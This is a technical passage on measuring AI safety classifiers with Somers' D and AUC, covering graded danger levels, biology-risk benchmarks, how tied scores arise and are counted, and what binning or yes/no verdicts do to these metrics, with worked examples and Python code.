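Suppose prompt length has a D of 0.25 on the ten prompts, against 0.708 for the classifier. Half the difference, 0.23, is roughly the share of pairs that only the score orders correctly minus the share that only length orders correctly. When the two disagree about a pair, the score is usually right, so length can't fully explain the classifier's performance, though the classifier may still rely on it in part. If length had the higher D, this test couldn't rule out length as the full explanation, but it wouldn't show that the classifier uses length at all.

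### More than two levels of danger

With the binary labels used so far, a request for a working weapon and a request for a mild insult would both count as dangerous. A graded label has more than two ordered levels, so it can rank the first as more dangerous than the second. The same formula for Somers' D works for graded labels, since it still divides by the number of pairs with different labels.

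Suppose the evaluator relabels the prompts at 0.95 and 0.30 as severe and those at 0.80 and 0.60 as moderate. This adds four pairs of a severe and a moderate prompt to the earlier 24, making 28 pairs with different labels. The severe prompt at 0.95 scores above both moderate prompts and the one at 0.30 scores below both, so the four new pairs cancel out and the numerator is still 17. D falls to 17/28 = 0.607, and the c-index to 22.5/28 = 0.804.

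The lower number reflects a real weakness, but it doesn't show which levels the classifier confuses. Computing an AUC for each pair of levels does:

| Levels compared | Pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| severe and benign | 12 | 9.5/12 = 0.792 |
| moderate and benign | 12 | 11/12 = 0.917 |
| severe and moderate | 4 | 2/4 = 0.500 |

This classifier separates moderate prompts from benign ones better than it separates severe ones, the opposite of what an operator would want. The graded D can't show this because it gives every discordant pair the same weight. Scoring a severe prompt below a benign one lowers D as much as scoring it below a moderate one.

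The graded D also changes with the mix of levels, unlike the two-class version. Replacing each benign prompt with ten copies would raise it from 0.607 to 170/244 = 0.697, because the four pairs of severe and moderate prompts would count for less. Hand and Till's multi-class measure avoids this problem by giving the AUC of every pair of classes equal weight. The three AUCs in the table average 0.736, however many copies of the benign prompts there are. But the average doesn't show which levels the classifier confuses.

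### Three sets of biology prompts

A benchmark for biological risk shows how far the mix in a test set can be from real traffic. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present 542 prompts that 15 experts wrote by hand. They built the benchmark to test whether AI models refuse the right requests, but an evaluator could also use its three sets as graded labels for a safety classifier:

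- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow range of topics with the highest risk, such as protocols for obtaining live dangerous pathogens.
- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern, work with legitimate purposes and notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers benign biology, including high-level or widely known information about risky topics.

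A graded D on these prompts would use 249 × 149 = 37,101 pairs from the first two sets, 249 × 144 = 35,856 from the first and last, and 149 × 144 = 21,456 from the last two. Pairs of catastrophic and dual-use prompts would make up 39% of the total, but their share would be tiny in real traffic. If a biology assistant received 100,000 benign requests, ten dual-use requests and one catastrophic request, pairs of dual-use and benign requests would make up 91% of the total, and only 10 of the 1.1 million pairs would match a catastrophic request with a dual-use one.

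A classifier that always scores benign requests lowest but scores catastrophic and dual-use requests in random order would get a graded D of about 0.61 on the benchmark and 0.99999 on this traffic. Neither number describes the classifier well. Three separate AUCs would describe it well in both cases, with values of 1 for benign versus dual-use, 1 for benign versus catastrophic, and 0.5 for dual-use versus catastrophic.

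The separate AUCs also match an operator's decisions more closely. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse questions from both risky sets for general users, answer dual-use questions from verified researchers and always answer questions about benign biology. For the public version of a model, the evaluator can merge the two risky sets and compare them with the benign one, which gives 57,312 pairs. For the researchers' version, the evaluator can compare the catastrophic set with the other two, which gives 72,957 pairs. The imaginary classifier would be perfect for the public version but poor for the researchers' version, where it would often block legitimate work or let catastrophic requests through.

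### Somers' D in published evaluations

A short literature search in October 2026 found no evaluation of a safety classifier that reports Somers' D. The closest use it found was in scoring reasoning traces, the step-by-step explanations that language models write before an answer. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces MarODE, a metric for the quality of these traces. To test it, the researchers deliberately damaged traces, for instance by breaking the logical order of the steps. Each trace received between zero and six kinds of damage, and its reference score fell by 0.1 for each kind, from 1.0 to as low as 0.4, which effectively made the score a graded label with seven levels. The researchers then used Somers' D to measure how closely MarODE and older metrics followed the reference score.

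On traces from one small Qwen model, MarODE had a D of 0.294, while the average for ROSCOE, an older family of metrics, was 0.082. That is an increase of 259%, consistent with the improvement of more than 250% that Nandi and colleagues advertise. Converted to the c-index, the same results are 0.647 and 0.541, an increase of only 20%. Both percentages are correct, but they differ because a random ranking has a D of 0 and a c-index of 0.5. A percentage improvement in a ranking metric means little without the two values behind it. Here, MarODE is clearly better than ROSCOE but still gets more than a third of the pairs wrong, if ties count as half wrong.

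The test result also depends heavily on how the levels are designed. A trace with three small flaws has a lower reference score than a trace with one fatal flaw, so a metric that ranked the trace with the fatal flaw lower would score worse. Separately, Nandi and colleagues compared MarODE with expert judgments of 600 traces from four datasets and found values of D between 0.17 and 0.34.

### What the levels mean

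A graded D is only as meaningful as its levels, and researchers have built those levels in very different ways. For *BioTIER*, experts sorted topics by how much harm misuse could do and who should have access. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,400 hazardous science questions into five levels, L1 to L5, by possible consequences, the question's intent and relevant regulations. L3 includes serious legal violations and harm to individuals, and L4 includes high-risk disruption of whole systems. Three language models rated each question, the majority decided, and human experts handled ties and cases in which a model refused to rate the question.

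Li and colleagues also found that 76% of the questions in SafeScientist, an earlier benchmark, are at L5, while two other benchmarks lean towards the lower levels. At least 89% of the pairs of SafeScientist questions with different levels include an L5 question, compared with 40% in a set with the same number of questions at every level. A graded D on SafeScientist would therefore mostly measure how well a classifier separates the most extreme questions from the rest, and it wouldn't be comparable with a graded D on a balanced set.

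These levels describe questions, but a classifier that reads answers needs levels for answers, which can differ from those of the questions. Li and colleagues score an answer by multiplying the level of the question by (E + N)/8, where E measures from 1 to 4 how usable the instructions are and N measures on the same scale how much risk the answer adds beyond public knowledge. A refusal scores zero. A vague answer to an L5 question, with E and N both at 1, scores 1.25, while a complete answer to an L2 question, with both at 4, scores 2. If an evaluator graded answers by the level of their questions, a classifier that ranked these two answers correctly would have the pair counted as discordant.

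People may not agree on a single scale of harm either. Three doctoral candidates agreed only moderately when they rated answers to 173 high-risk questions for overall harmfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.568 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When they rated usability and added risk separately, alpha was 0.811 for usability and 0.768 for added risk. This suggests that an evaluator who needs graded labels should have raters score the components separately and then combine the scores.

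### Levels built from disagreement

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) used three existing guard models to judge each request and response about an image in their dataset, *SafeAtlas-VL*. Qwen3Guard has three possible answers, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 have two each, which gives 12 possible combinations. The researchers ran all three guards on data already labeled safe or unsafe, measured how often each combination was unsafe, and then grouped the combinations into five levels.

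| Level | Requests actually unsafe | Responses actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

These levels mostly measure how likely an item is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. A crude insult that all three guards flag belongs to the top level, but if only some of them flag a subtle question about a weapon, it belongs in the middle. Some of the disagreement may also arise because Qwen3Guard only reads text, so it can't recognise a request that is dangerous only because of the image. A high graded D on this dataset would show that a classifier reproduces the guards' joint confidence, but not that it ranks the most harmful requests highest.

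Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier to return one of the five levels and a continuous score. The classifier computes a single number *r* for each item and compares it with four learned cut-off points to get the probabilities that the item is above level 1, above level 2, and so on up to level 4. The score is 25 times the sum of these probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 100. If the four probabilities are 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 25 × 2.9 = 72.5. The score rises with *r*, so Somers' D is the same whether it is calculated from the score or from *r*.

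Five annotators compared 600 pairs of items to test whether small differences in this score are meaningful. For each pair, they chose the riskier item or called a tie. Wang and colleagues report how often the annotators chose the item with the higher score (concordance) and how often they chose it or called a tie (non-reversal). The other columns in this table can be calculated from these two rates.

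| Difference in score | Higher-scoring item riskier | Tie | Lower-scoring item riskier | Score correct, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 55% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% | 73% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 97% |

The first row shows why the denominator matters. Its concordance of 34.4% looks worse than guessing, but the annotators saw no difference in 37.5% of those pairs. If their judgments serve as the reference labels, Somers' D leaves the tied pairs out because both items have the same label. The score ranks 55% of the remaining pairs correctly, which gives a D of about 0.10, only slightly better than chance. By the same calculation, D is about 0.84 when the scores differ by 15 to 30 points.

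Somers' D counts a concordant pair the same whether its scores differ by 1 point or by 60. An evaluator of this classifier could therefore also report D separately for pairs with small and large score differences, or at least report the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than 5 points.

The reference levels also contain errors. In a separate test on 600 items, the original levels matched the annotators' most common choice 52.5% of the time, while the largest version of the classifier trained on those levels matched it 59.8% of the time. So when the classifier appears to make mistakes on a test set built in the same way, the label is probably wrong in some of those cases.

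The problem is worst between neighbouring levels. In another check of the original levels, annotators picked the higher-level item as riskier in 61.8% of pairs one level apart and 80.2% of pairs further apart. Wang and colleagues' test set has 400 requests at each of the five levels, so 40% of the pairs in a graded D would come from neighbouring levels. An evaluator can recompute D without those pairs. If two classifiers differ only when neighbouring levels are included, the evaluator should check a sample of the labels by hand before calling either classifier better.

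## Counting tied scores

So far, a tie between a dangerous and a benign prompt has counted as half a point. Other rules would make little difference for the ten prompts, which have only one tied pair. But a classifier that gives most prompts a score of exactly 0 or 1 can have ties in a quarter of its pairs. The rule for ties can then matter more than the choice between two classifiers.

### Where exact ties come from

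Several ordinary steps in computing and storing scores create exact ties, even though scores between 0 and 1 look continuous.

Low numerical precision is probably the hardest cause of ties to notice. Many language models compute in bfloat16 (BF16), a format that stores each number in 16 bits, with only 7 for the fraction. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart. The largest BF16 number below 1 is 0.99609375, and anything between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to exactly 1. After a sigmoid, all raw scores above about 6.2 are therefore tied at 1. The same happens above about 17 in 32-bit formats and about 37 in 64-bit formats.

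Floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1, so raw scores of −8 and −9 still give different results in BF16, and the ties appear mostly among the prompts that look most dangerous. If the developer instead computes the probability of "safe" in BF16 and subtracts it from 1, the ties appear among the prompts that look safest, and every prompt that the model rates as very likely safe gets exactly 0.

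*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in search models, which score each passage's relevance to a query. Qwen3-Reranker gave the top 1,000 passages for a query an average of 999 different scores in 32-bit precision but only 444 in BF16. It computes each score by applying a softmax to two values, as Shieldstral does with its values for "yes" and "no", so guard models could easily have the same problem.

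Rounding has a similar effect. If a log file keeps two decimals, a benign prompt scored 0.001 and a dangerous one scored 0.004 both become 0.00. Developers also clip probabilities to avoid taking the logarithm of 0, which raises every score below the limit to the limit itself. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of image classifiers that can decline to answer, uses a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and few scores are likely to be that low. A limit of 0.01 would create many more ties.

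Default values are a more serious problem. When a language model writes its rating as text, code that can't find a number in the reply may fill in 0. Some of these failures are refusals, and a model is more likely to refuse to rate a request for a nerve agent than a request for a recipe. The default therefore ties some of the most dangerous prompts with the safest ones. Giving ties half credit doesn't fix this, because the dangerous prompts still rank below every benign prompt that scores above 0. An evaluator should count the failures separately for each label and score them according to what the deployed system does. If the system blocks a prompt whenever the rating fails, those prompts belong at the top of the ranking.

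A cascade can produce ties too. Suppose the first stage passes 95% of benign prompts and 10% of dangerous ones, and the log gives all of them a final score of 0. Then 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the pairs are tied. The evaluator could order these prompts by their first-stage scores, but the ties are real for the system as a whole, because it lets all of these prompts through and no threshold on the final score can separate them. Ties from rounding are different, because the developer can remove them by keeping more digits. Classifiers designed to have only a few possible scores raise separate problems.

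### A saturated classifier

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 100 dangerous and 1,000 benign prompts, and most scores are at one end of the scale or the other.

| Score | Dangerous prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 40 | 50 |
| in between | 30 | 150 |
| exactly 0 | 30 | 800 |

When both prompts in a pair score in between, the dangerous one scores higher two thirds of the time and lower one third. The next table shows each kind of pair as a share of all 100,000 pairs.

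| | Benign at 1 | Benign in between | Benign at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous at 1** | 2% tied | 6% concordant | 32% concordant |
| **Dangerous in between** | 1.5% discordant | 3% concordant, 1.5% discordant | 24% concordant |
| **Dangerous at 0** | 1.5% discordant | 4.5% discordant | 24% tied |

Of the pairs, 65% are concordant, 9% are discordant and 26% are tied. The AUC is 0.65 if ties count as losses, 0.78 if they count as half a win and 0.91 if they count as wins. A second classifier with no ties and an AUC of 0.85 would score higher than this one if ties count as half a win, but lower if they count as wins.

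Most of the difference comes from 30 dangerous prompts that the classifier missed completely. They have the same score as 800 benign prompts, but the optimistic rule counts each of them as ranked above all 800.

Only half credit for ties keeps the AUC consistent with Somers' D. Here, Somers' D is 0.65 − 0.09 = 0.56, and doubling the half-credit AUC of 0.78 and subtracting 1 also gives 0.56. The same conversion gives 0.30 from the pessimistic AUC and 0.82 from the optimistic one.

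### Why a tie is worth half a point

One argument for half credit imagines that someone has to put the tied prompts in order, perhaps because reviewers read them one at a time, and does so at random. Any tied dangerous prompt is then as likely to land above a given tied benign prompt as below it, so each tied pair earns one point with a probability of one half. The results for different pairs depend on each other, but expected values still add up. With P concordant pairs, T tied pairs and N pairs in total,

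expected AUC = (P + T/2)/N.

For the saturated classifier, that is (65,000 + 13,000)/100,000 = 0.78.

This formula is better than shuffling the tied prompts once, because a single shuffle adds noise. If *d* dangerous and *b* benign prompts share a score, the number of points from ordering them randomly has a variance of *db*(*d* + *b* + 1)/12. For the saturated classifier, shuffling both groups of ties gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.013. With a test set one tenth the size, the standard deviation would be 0.041, which is larger than many differences between published classifiers.

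The other argument uses the ROC curve. At a threshold of 1, the saturated classifier has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.05. No threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 0.05, but the operator could flag a random share *q* of the prompts that score 1. The TPR would then average 0.40*q* and the FPR 0.05*q*. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.40).

If a tied group contains a share *t* of the dangerous prompts and a share *f* of the benign ones, its line rises by *t* over a width of *f*. The triangle under the line has an area of *ft*/2, and the tied pairs make up a share *ft* of all pairs, so each tied pair counts as half a pair in the AUC. For the prompts scored 0, the line runs from (0.20, 0.70) to (1, 1), and the triangle has an area of 0.80 × 0.30/2 = 0.12.

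Counting ties as wins would replace the slanted line with a step that goes up and then right, while counting them as losses would make it go right and then up. An operator who can't tell the tied prompts apart could reach the corner of the first, optimistic step only by luck.

### How code decides

The rule for ties can depend on a single character of code. This function makes it explicit:

```python
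def auc_pairs(dangerous, benign, tie):
    points = sum(1 if d > b else tie if d == b else 0
                 for d in dangerous for b in benign)
    return points / (len(dangerous) * len(benign))
```

For the saturated classifier, the function returns 0.65, 0.78 or 0.91 when `tie` is 0, 0.5 or 1. Code that counts only pairs with `d > b` treats ties as losses, and code that counts `d >= b` treats them as wins. Giving ties half credit produces the average of the two results. *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018) describes a similar correction. Its first results for one method were too optimistic because the code ranked a correct answer below only the candidates that scored strictly higher. The researchers then averaged the strict and non-strict counts.

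A third possibility is that nobody chose a rule at all:

```python
def auc_by_row(scores, labels):       # label 1 = dangerous
    order = sorted(range(len(scores)), key=lambda i: scores[i])
    below = points = 0
    for i in order:
        if labels[i] == 1:
            points += below
        else:
            below += 1
    return points / (below * sum(labels))
```

Python's sort leaves tied items in their original order, so the result depends on the order of the rows. The function returns 0.65 if the dangerous prompts come first in the file, because they end up below the benign prompts with the same score, and 0.91 if the benign prompts come first. Sorting from the highest score to the lowest would swap the two results.

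Test sets often list all the items with one label first, because someone made them by joining two files. Yang and colleagues found this in AskUbuntuDupQuestions, a dataset for finding duplicate questions. The evaluation code places every correct match ahead of every wrong one, so breaking ties by row order always produces the highest result that any ordering of the ties could give.

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives half credit. A comment in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* notes that scores typically have "many tied values". The code keeps one point on the ROC curve for each distinct score, which means that tied prompts enter the curve together. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *auc* function, it then computes the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. Debian's *_ranking.py*, an archived copy of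 the same file from version 1.4.2, handles ties in the same way.

The code treats two scores as tied only if they are exactly equal. Yang and colleagues note that, in low precision, a model's internal values for the same input can change with the number of inputs it processes at once. If a test set contains the same prompt twice, the two copies could therefore get slightly different scores, and the AUC would count them as ordered rather than tied.

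According to Yang and colleagues, MTEB, a common package for testing search models, breaks ties arbitrarily, for example by document ID, when it cuts off a ranked list. To find out how an unfamiliar package handles ties in the AUC, an evaluator can run it on the ten prompts from the earlier example. A result of 0.854 means the tie got half credit, 0.833 means it counted as a loss, and 0.875 means it counted as a win. If reversing the rows changes the result, the package uses row order to break ties.

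### Published rankings that depended on ties

The clearest example is knowledge-graph completion. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To test a model, researchers hide one part of a true triple, have the model score every possible replacement, and record the rank of the correct one. They often report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank. A correct answer in first place contributes 1, one in second place 0.5, and one in hundredth place 0.01.

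Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, investigated several neural models with surprisingly large reported gains. The evaluation code for these models put the correct answer first among candidates with the same score. Under this rule, a model that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect result. Sun and colleagues retested the models on the dataset FB15k-237, placing the correct answer first, last or at a random position among the ties. The table shows the MRR of five models.

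| Model | As published | First among ties | Random | Last among ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

When ties were broken at random, the two best models became the two worst. In one example for ConvKB, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had exactly the same score as the correct answer. Sun and colleagues traced the ties to ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. It set 87% of the values in ConvKB and 92% of those in CapsE to zero, compared with 41% in ConvE, so the rest of the model received almost the same input for many different candidates.

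Another model in the study, KBAT, fell from 0.518 to 0.157 because test data had leaked into its training and inflated its published result. Ties did not cause this drop, since KBAT scored 0.157 under all three rules.

These ties would have affected an AUC much less than they affected the MRR. On average, CapsE gave 197 wrong candidates the same score as the correct answer, which is only 1.4% of the about 14,500 candidates. The average rank of the correct answer was 305 with the optimistic rule and 403 with random tie-breaking, which corresponds to AUCs of roughly 0.98 and 0.97. The MRR fell so far because it depends mostly on the first few places. An AUC changes a lot only if a large share of all pairs is tied, as with the saturated classifier.

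Researchers in this field disagree about the best remedy. Sun and colleagues recommend a random position, and their results barely changed across five random seeds. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) prefer the mean of the best and worst possible ranks, because random results are not always reproducible. For the AUC, the mean rank gives exactly the expected result of random tie-breaking, so breaking ties at random only adds noise. For other metrics, the two can differ. If a correct answer ties with one wrong answer for first place, its mean rank of 1.5 gives a reciprocal rank of 0.67, but random tie-breaking gives an average reciprocal rank of 0.75. Like reciprocal rank, average precision isn't a simple sum over pairs, so it needs its own treatment of ties.

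Berrendorf and colleagues also looked at published code and found three works that used the mean rank, eight that used the optimistic rank and fourteen that used whatever position the sort produced. The papers usually didn't explain the choice. *MLMLM* (2020), a later method for the same task, sensibly breaks ties at random and compares its results only with those of methods tested in a similar way.

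In the search study by Yang and colleagues, low numerical precision alone reversed a ranking. They compared Qwen3-Reranker with another model, gte, on 717 queries with 100 passages each. Their metric, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages rank in the top ten, especially near the top.

| Precision and rule for ties | Qwen3-Reranker | gte |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, row order | 75.04 | 74.48 |
| BF16, average over all orders of tied passages | 68.38 | 74.22 |
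| BF16 model with a 32-bit final step, average over all orders | 73.35 | 74.34 |
| 32-bit throughout | 73.53 | 74.14 |

Breaking ties by row order makes Qwen3-Reranker appear better than gte. Averaging over the ties puts gte ahead, as in the 32-bit results, but makes Qwen3-Reranker look about five points worse than it does there. The average correctly measures the rounded scores, but rounding has erased many real differences between passages. Half credit in the AUC also measures the rounded scores correctly, but it understates how well the model ranks tied prompts if the unrounded scores order them better than chance.

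Yang and colleagues recover most of the loss by converting the model's raw values to 32 bits just before the softmax or sigmoid, which takes one line of code and very little computing time. The conversion can't separate prompts whose raw values are already equal. The problem was smaller on another group of retrieval datasets, where row order inflated Qwen3-Reranker's result by 0.68 points on average, compared with 6.66 points here.

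### Checking for ties

An evaluator can start by counting the distinct scores and listing the most common ones for each label. A default value often shows up as a large group at exactly 0 or 0.5. But the number of distinct scores can be misleading. The saturated classifier could have 182 different scores and still have 26% of its pairs tied, while a thousand benign prompts with the same score create no ties between dangerous and benign prompts if no dangerous prompt shares that score.

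The share of tied pairs is more informative. For each score, the evaluator multiplies the number of dangerous prompts by the number of benign ones, adds up the products and divides by the number of pairs:

```python
from collections import Counter

def tied_share(dangerous, benign):
    d, b = Counter(dangerous), Counter(benign)
    return sum(d[s] * b[s] for s in d) / (len(dangerous) * len(benign))
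```

The optimistic AUC is above the AUC with half credit by half the share of tied pairs, and the pessimistic AUC is below it by the same amount. If 0.2% of the pairs are tied, the rule for counting ties can change the AUC by at most 0.001 in either direction, and the evaluator can usually ignore it. If 26% are tied, the rule can change the AUC by up to 0.13 in either direction.

Two further tests check the code. Shuffling the rows should leave the AUC unchanged, apart from tiny rounding errors. Changing the sign of every score should turn the AUC into 1 minus the AUC, because concordant pairs become discordant and ties stay ties. For the saturated classifier, the results are:

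| Rule for ties | AUC | AUC with signs changed | Sum | Effect of shuffling the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.74 | none |
| Half a point | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 | none |
| Win | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.26 | none |
| Row order (`auc_by_row`, dangerous rows first) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.74 | AUC moves to about 0.78 |

Both tests are necessary. Shuffling doesn't detect code that always counts ties as wins or always as losses. The sign test can miss code that breaks ties by row order if the rows are well mixed, because about half of the ties then count as wins.

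For the sign test, the evaluator should use −*s* rather than 1 − *s*, because subtracting from 1 can create ties and changing the sign never does. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ both give exactly 1, so prompts with scores of 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸ would become tied.

A report can state its rule for ties in one sentence. Gogulapati, for example, uses standard ranks for the AUC and the expected value under a random order for a second metric. If the report also gives the share of tied pairs, readers can work out the AUC under other rules. An AUC of 0.78 with half credit for ties and 26% of pairs tied becomes 0.65 with no credit and 0.91 with full credit.

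## Evaluating classifiers that give only a few score levels or a yes/no verdict

A classifier that sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe gives many prompts the same score, and one that answers only yes or no creates even more ties. Both still have a valid AUC if tied pairs get half credit. Comparing that AUC with the AUC of a continuous score causes problems, however, because making the output coarser changes the AUC even if the underlying model stays the same.

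### What binning does to the AUC

Suppose a developer replaces a continuous score with a few levels, or bins. A dangerous and a benign prompt in different bins keep their order, while two in the same bin become tied. A tie costs half a point if the pair was concordant and gains half a point if it was discordant. Pairs that were already tied don't change. If C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs that fall into one bin, and N is the number of all pairs with different labels, then

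change in AUC = −½ × (C − D)/N.

The ten prompts from the earlier example show that this change can go either way. The dangerous prompts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the benign ones 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With cuts at 0.35 and 0.75, the middle bin contains the dangerous prompt at 0.60 and the benign ones at 0.70 and 0.40, so one discordant pair and one concordant pair become ties. The bottom bin contains the dangerous prompt at 0.30 and four benign ones, three of which had lower scores. In total, binning turns four concordant pairs and one discordant pair into ties, so the AUC falls by ½ × 3/24, from 0.854 to 0.792.

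Moving the lower cut to 0.25 puts both prompts that scored 0.30 into the middle bin. Binning now turns two concordant and three discordant pairs into ties, and the AUC rises to 0.875.

| Output | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | AUC | Somers' D | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
| Cuts at 0.35 and 0.75 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.792 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
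| Cuts at 0.25 and 0.75 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| One cut at 0.5 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 0.792 | 0.583 | 0.875 |

Binning raises the AUC only if the scores inside the bins order the prompts worse than chance. On a large test set, this would suggest that small score differences in that range are misleading. On ten prompts it is more likely to be luck, and an evaluator who tries several cuts and keeps the best one is selecting for luck. It's safer to fix the cuts in advance or on separate validation data.

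As with other ties, the original AUC can differ from the binned AUC by at most half the share of tied pairs. With cuts at 0.35 and 0.75, 6 of the 24 pairs are tied, so someone who sees only the three levels can conclude that the original AUC is between 0.667 and 0.917.

Gamma rises in all three coarse versions because it leaves out tied pairs, and the pairs tied by binning are often the hardest for the classifier to rank. A classifier that flagged only the prompt at 0.95 would miss three of the four dangerous prompts but still have a gamma of 1. Its Somers' D would be 0.25. Gamma therefore tends to be higher for coarser output, which makes it unsuitable for comparing classifiers with different numbers of levels.

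*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) measures how much worse a score can perform after a cut, though on a different task: predicting when a model misjudges whether a text supports or opposes something. A second language model rated the evidence for each possible stance from 0 to 3. The score is the highest rating among the stances the first model did not choose, minus the rating of the stance it chose. It is a whole number from −3 to 3, and a higher number means that the first model is more likely to be wrong.

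This seven-level score had an average AUC of 0.735 over 12 combinations of dataset and model. A yes/no version, which flagged every result of 0 or more, averaged 0.654 and did worse in all 12. By the identity, the yes/no cut turned more concordant than discordant pairs into ties, and the difference was about 16% of all pairs. Allowing more than seven levels, by asking for decimals between 0 and 3 instead of whole numbers, left the average AUC at 0.735, though decimals did better on one dataset and worse on another.

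### The AUC of a verdict

A yes/no verdict is the coarsest useful output. A pair is concordant if the classifier flags the dangerous prompt and passes the benign one, which happens in a share TPR × (1 − FPR) of pairs. It is discordant if the classifier does the opposite, in a share (1 − TPR) × FPR. Subtracting the second from the first gives

Somers' D = TPR − FPR,

which is also known as Youden's J, a common measure of the quality of medical tests. The AUC follows from the usual conversion:

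AUC = (D + 1)/2 = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

This is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous prompts that the classifier flags and the share of benign prompts that it passes. At a threshold of 0.5, the example classifier flags three of the four dangerous prompts and passes five of the six benign ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 0.833)/2 = 0.792, as in the table.

The same formula works for published verdicts. On the Taiwanese test set described earlier, Llama Guard had a TPR of 0.564 and an FPR of 0.026, which gives a J of 0.538 and a balanced accuracy of 0.769. TWGuard, the version that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned on Taiwanese prompts, had a TPR of 0.940 and an FPR of 0.002, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a classifier that passed every prompt would be right 80% of the time on this test set but have a balanced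 accuracy of 0.5.

The output of a classifier with three levels, such as Qwen3Guard, can be turned into a yes/no verdict in two ways, depending on whether the middle level counts as safe or unsafe. An evaluator can also compute one AUC from all three levels, which can be much higher than either verdict's AUC. Suppose the bins with cuts at 0.25 and 0.75 are called safe, controversial and unsafe. Counting controversial as unsafe gives a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.5, while counting it as safe gives a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0. Both verdicts have an AUC of 0.75, but the three-level AUC is 0.875. The three-level figure suits a system that can treat the middle level separately, for instance by sending those prompts to a reviewer. If the system can only block or allow, the evaluator should report the AUC of the verdict the system will use.

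### Why a verdict looks worse than a score

The example classifier has an AUC of 0.854 when computed from its scores and 0.792 when computed from its yes/no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. If one company published the scores and another sold the same classifier with only the verdict, the second product would look worse on AUC.

The gap depends on the threshold and can be very large when the threshold is strict. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested four safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, with 250 of the benign prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The paper gives the AUC of each classifier's scores and its TPR at an FPR of 1%. The last column applies the formula for a verdict to that TPR.

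| Classifier | AUC of the scores | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC of a verdict at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.783 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.647 |

If a provider returned only a yes/no verdict from ShieldGemma, with the threshold set for few false alarms, its AUC would be 0.647, and a mediocre classifier with continuous scores could easily score higher. The verdict's AUC correctly reflects that customers who can't see the scores have less information, but it also depends on the threshold, as TPR and FPR do.

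In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2020), John Muschelli criticised reporting an AUC for a yes/no verdict. Such a verdict gives only one point on the ROC curve besides the two corners. Software usually joins these three points with straight lines, and Muschelli argued that the resulting area can be misleading. He recommended that researchers say how they fill in the curve, and he discussed the merits of a step function, which gives no credit for ties.

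The objection has some merit because the straight lines represent choices that hardly any operator would make. To reach the middle of the line above the example verdict, an operator would have to flag, at random, half of the prompts that the classifier passed. This would raise the TPR from 0.75 to 0.875 and the FPR from 0.17 to 0.58. The step function leaves out such options, so its AUC would be only TPR × (1 − FPR) = 0.625.

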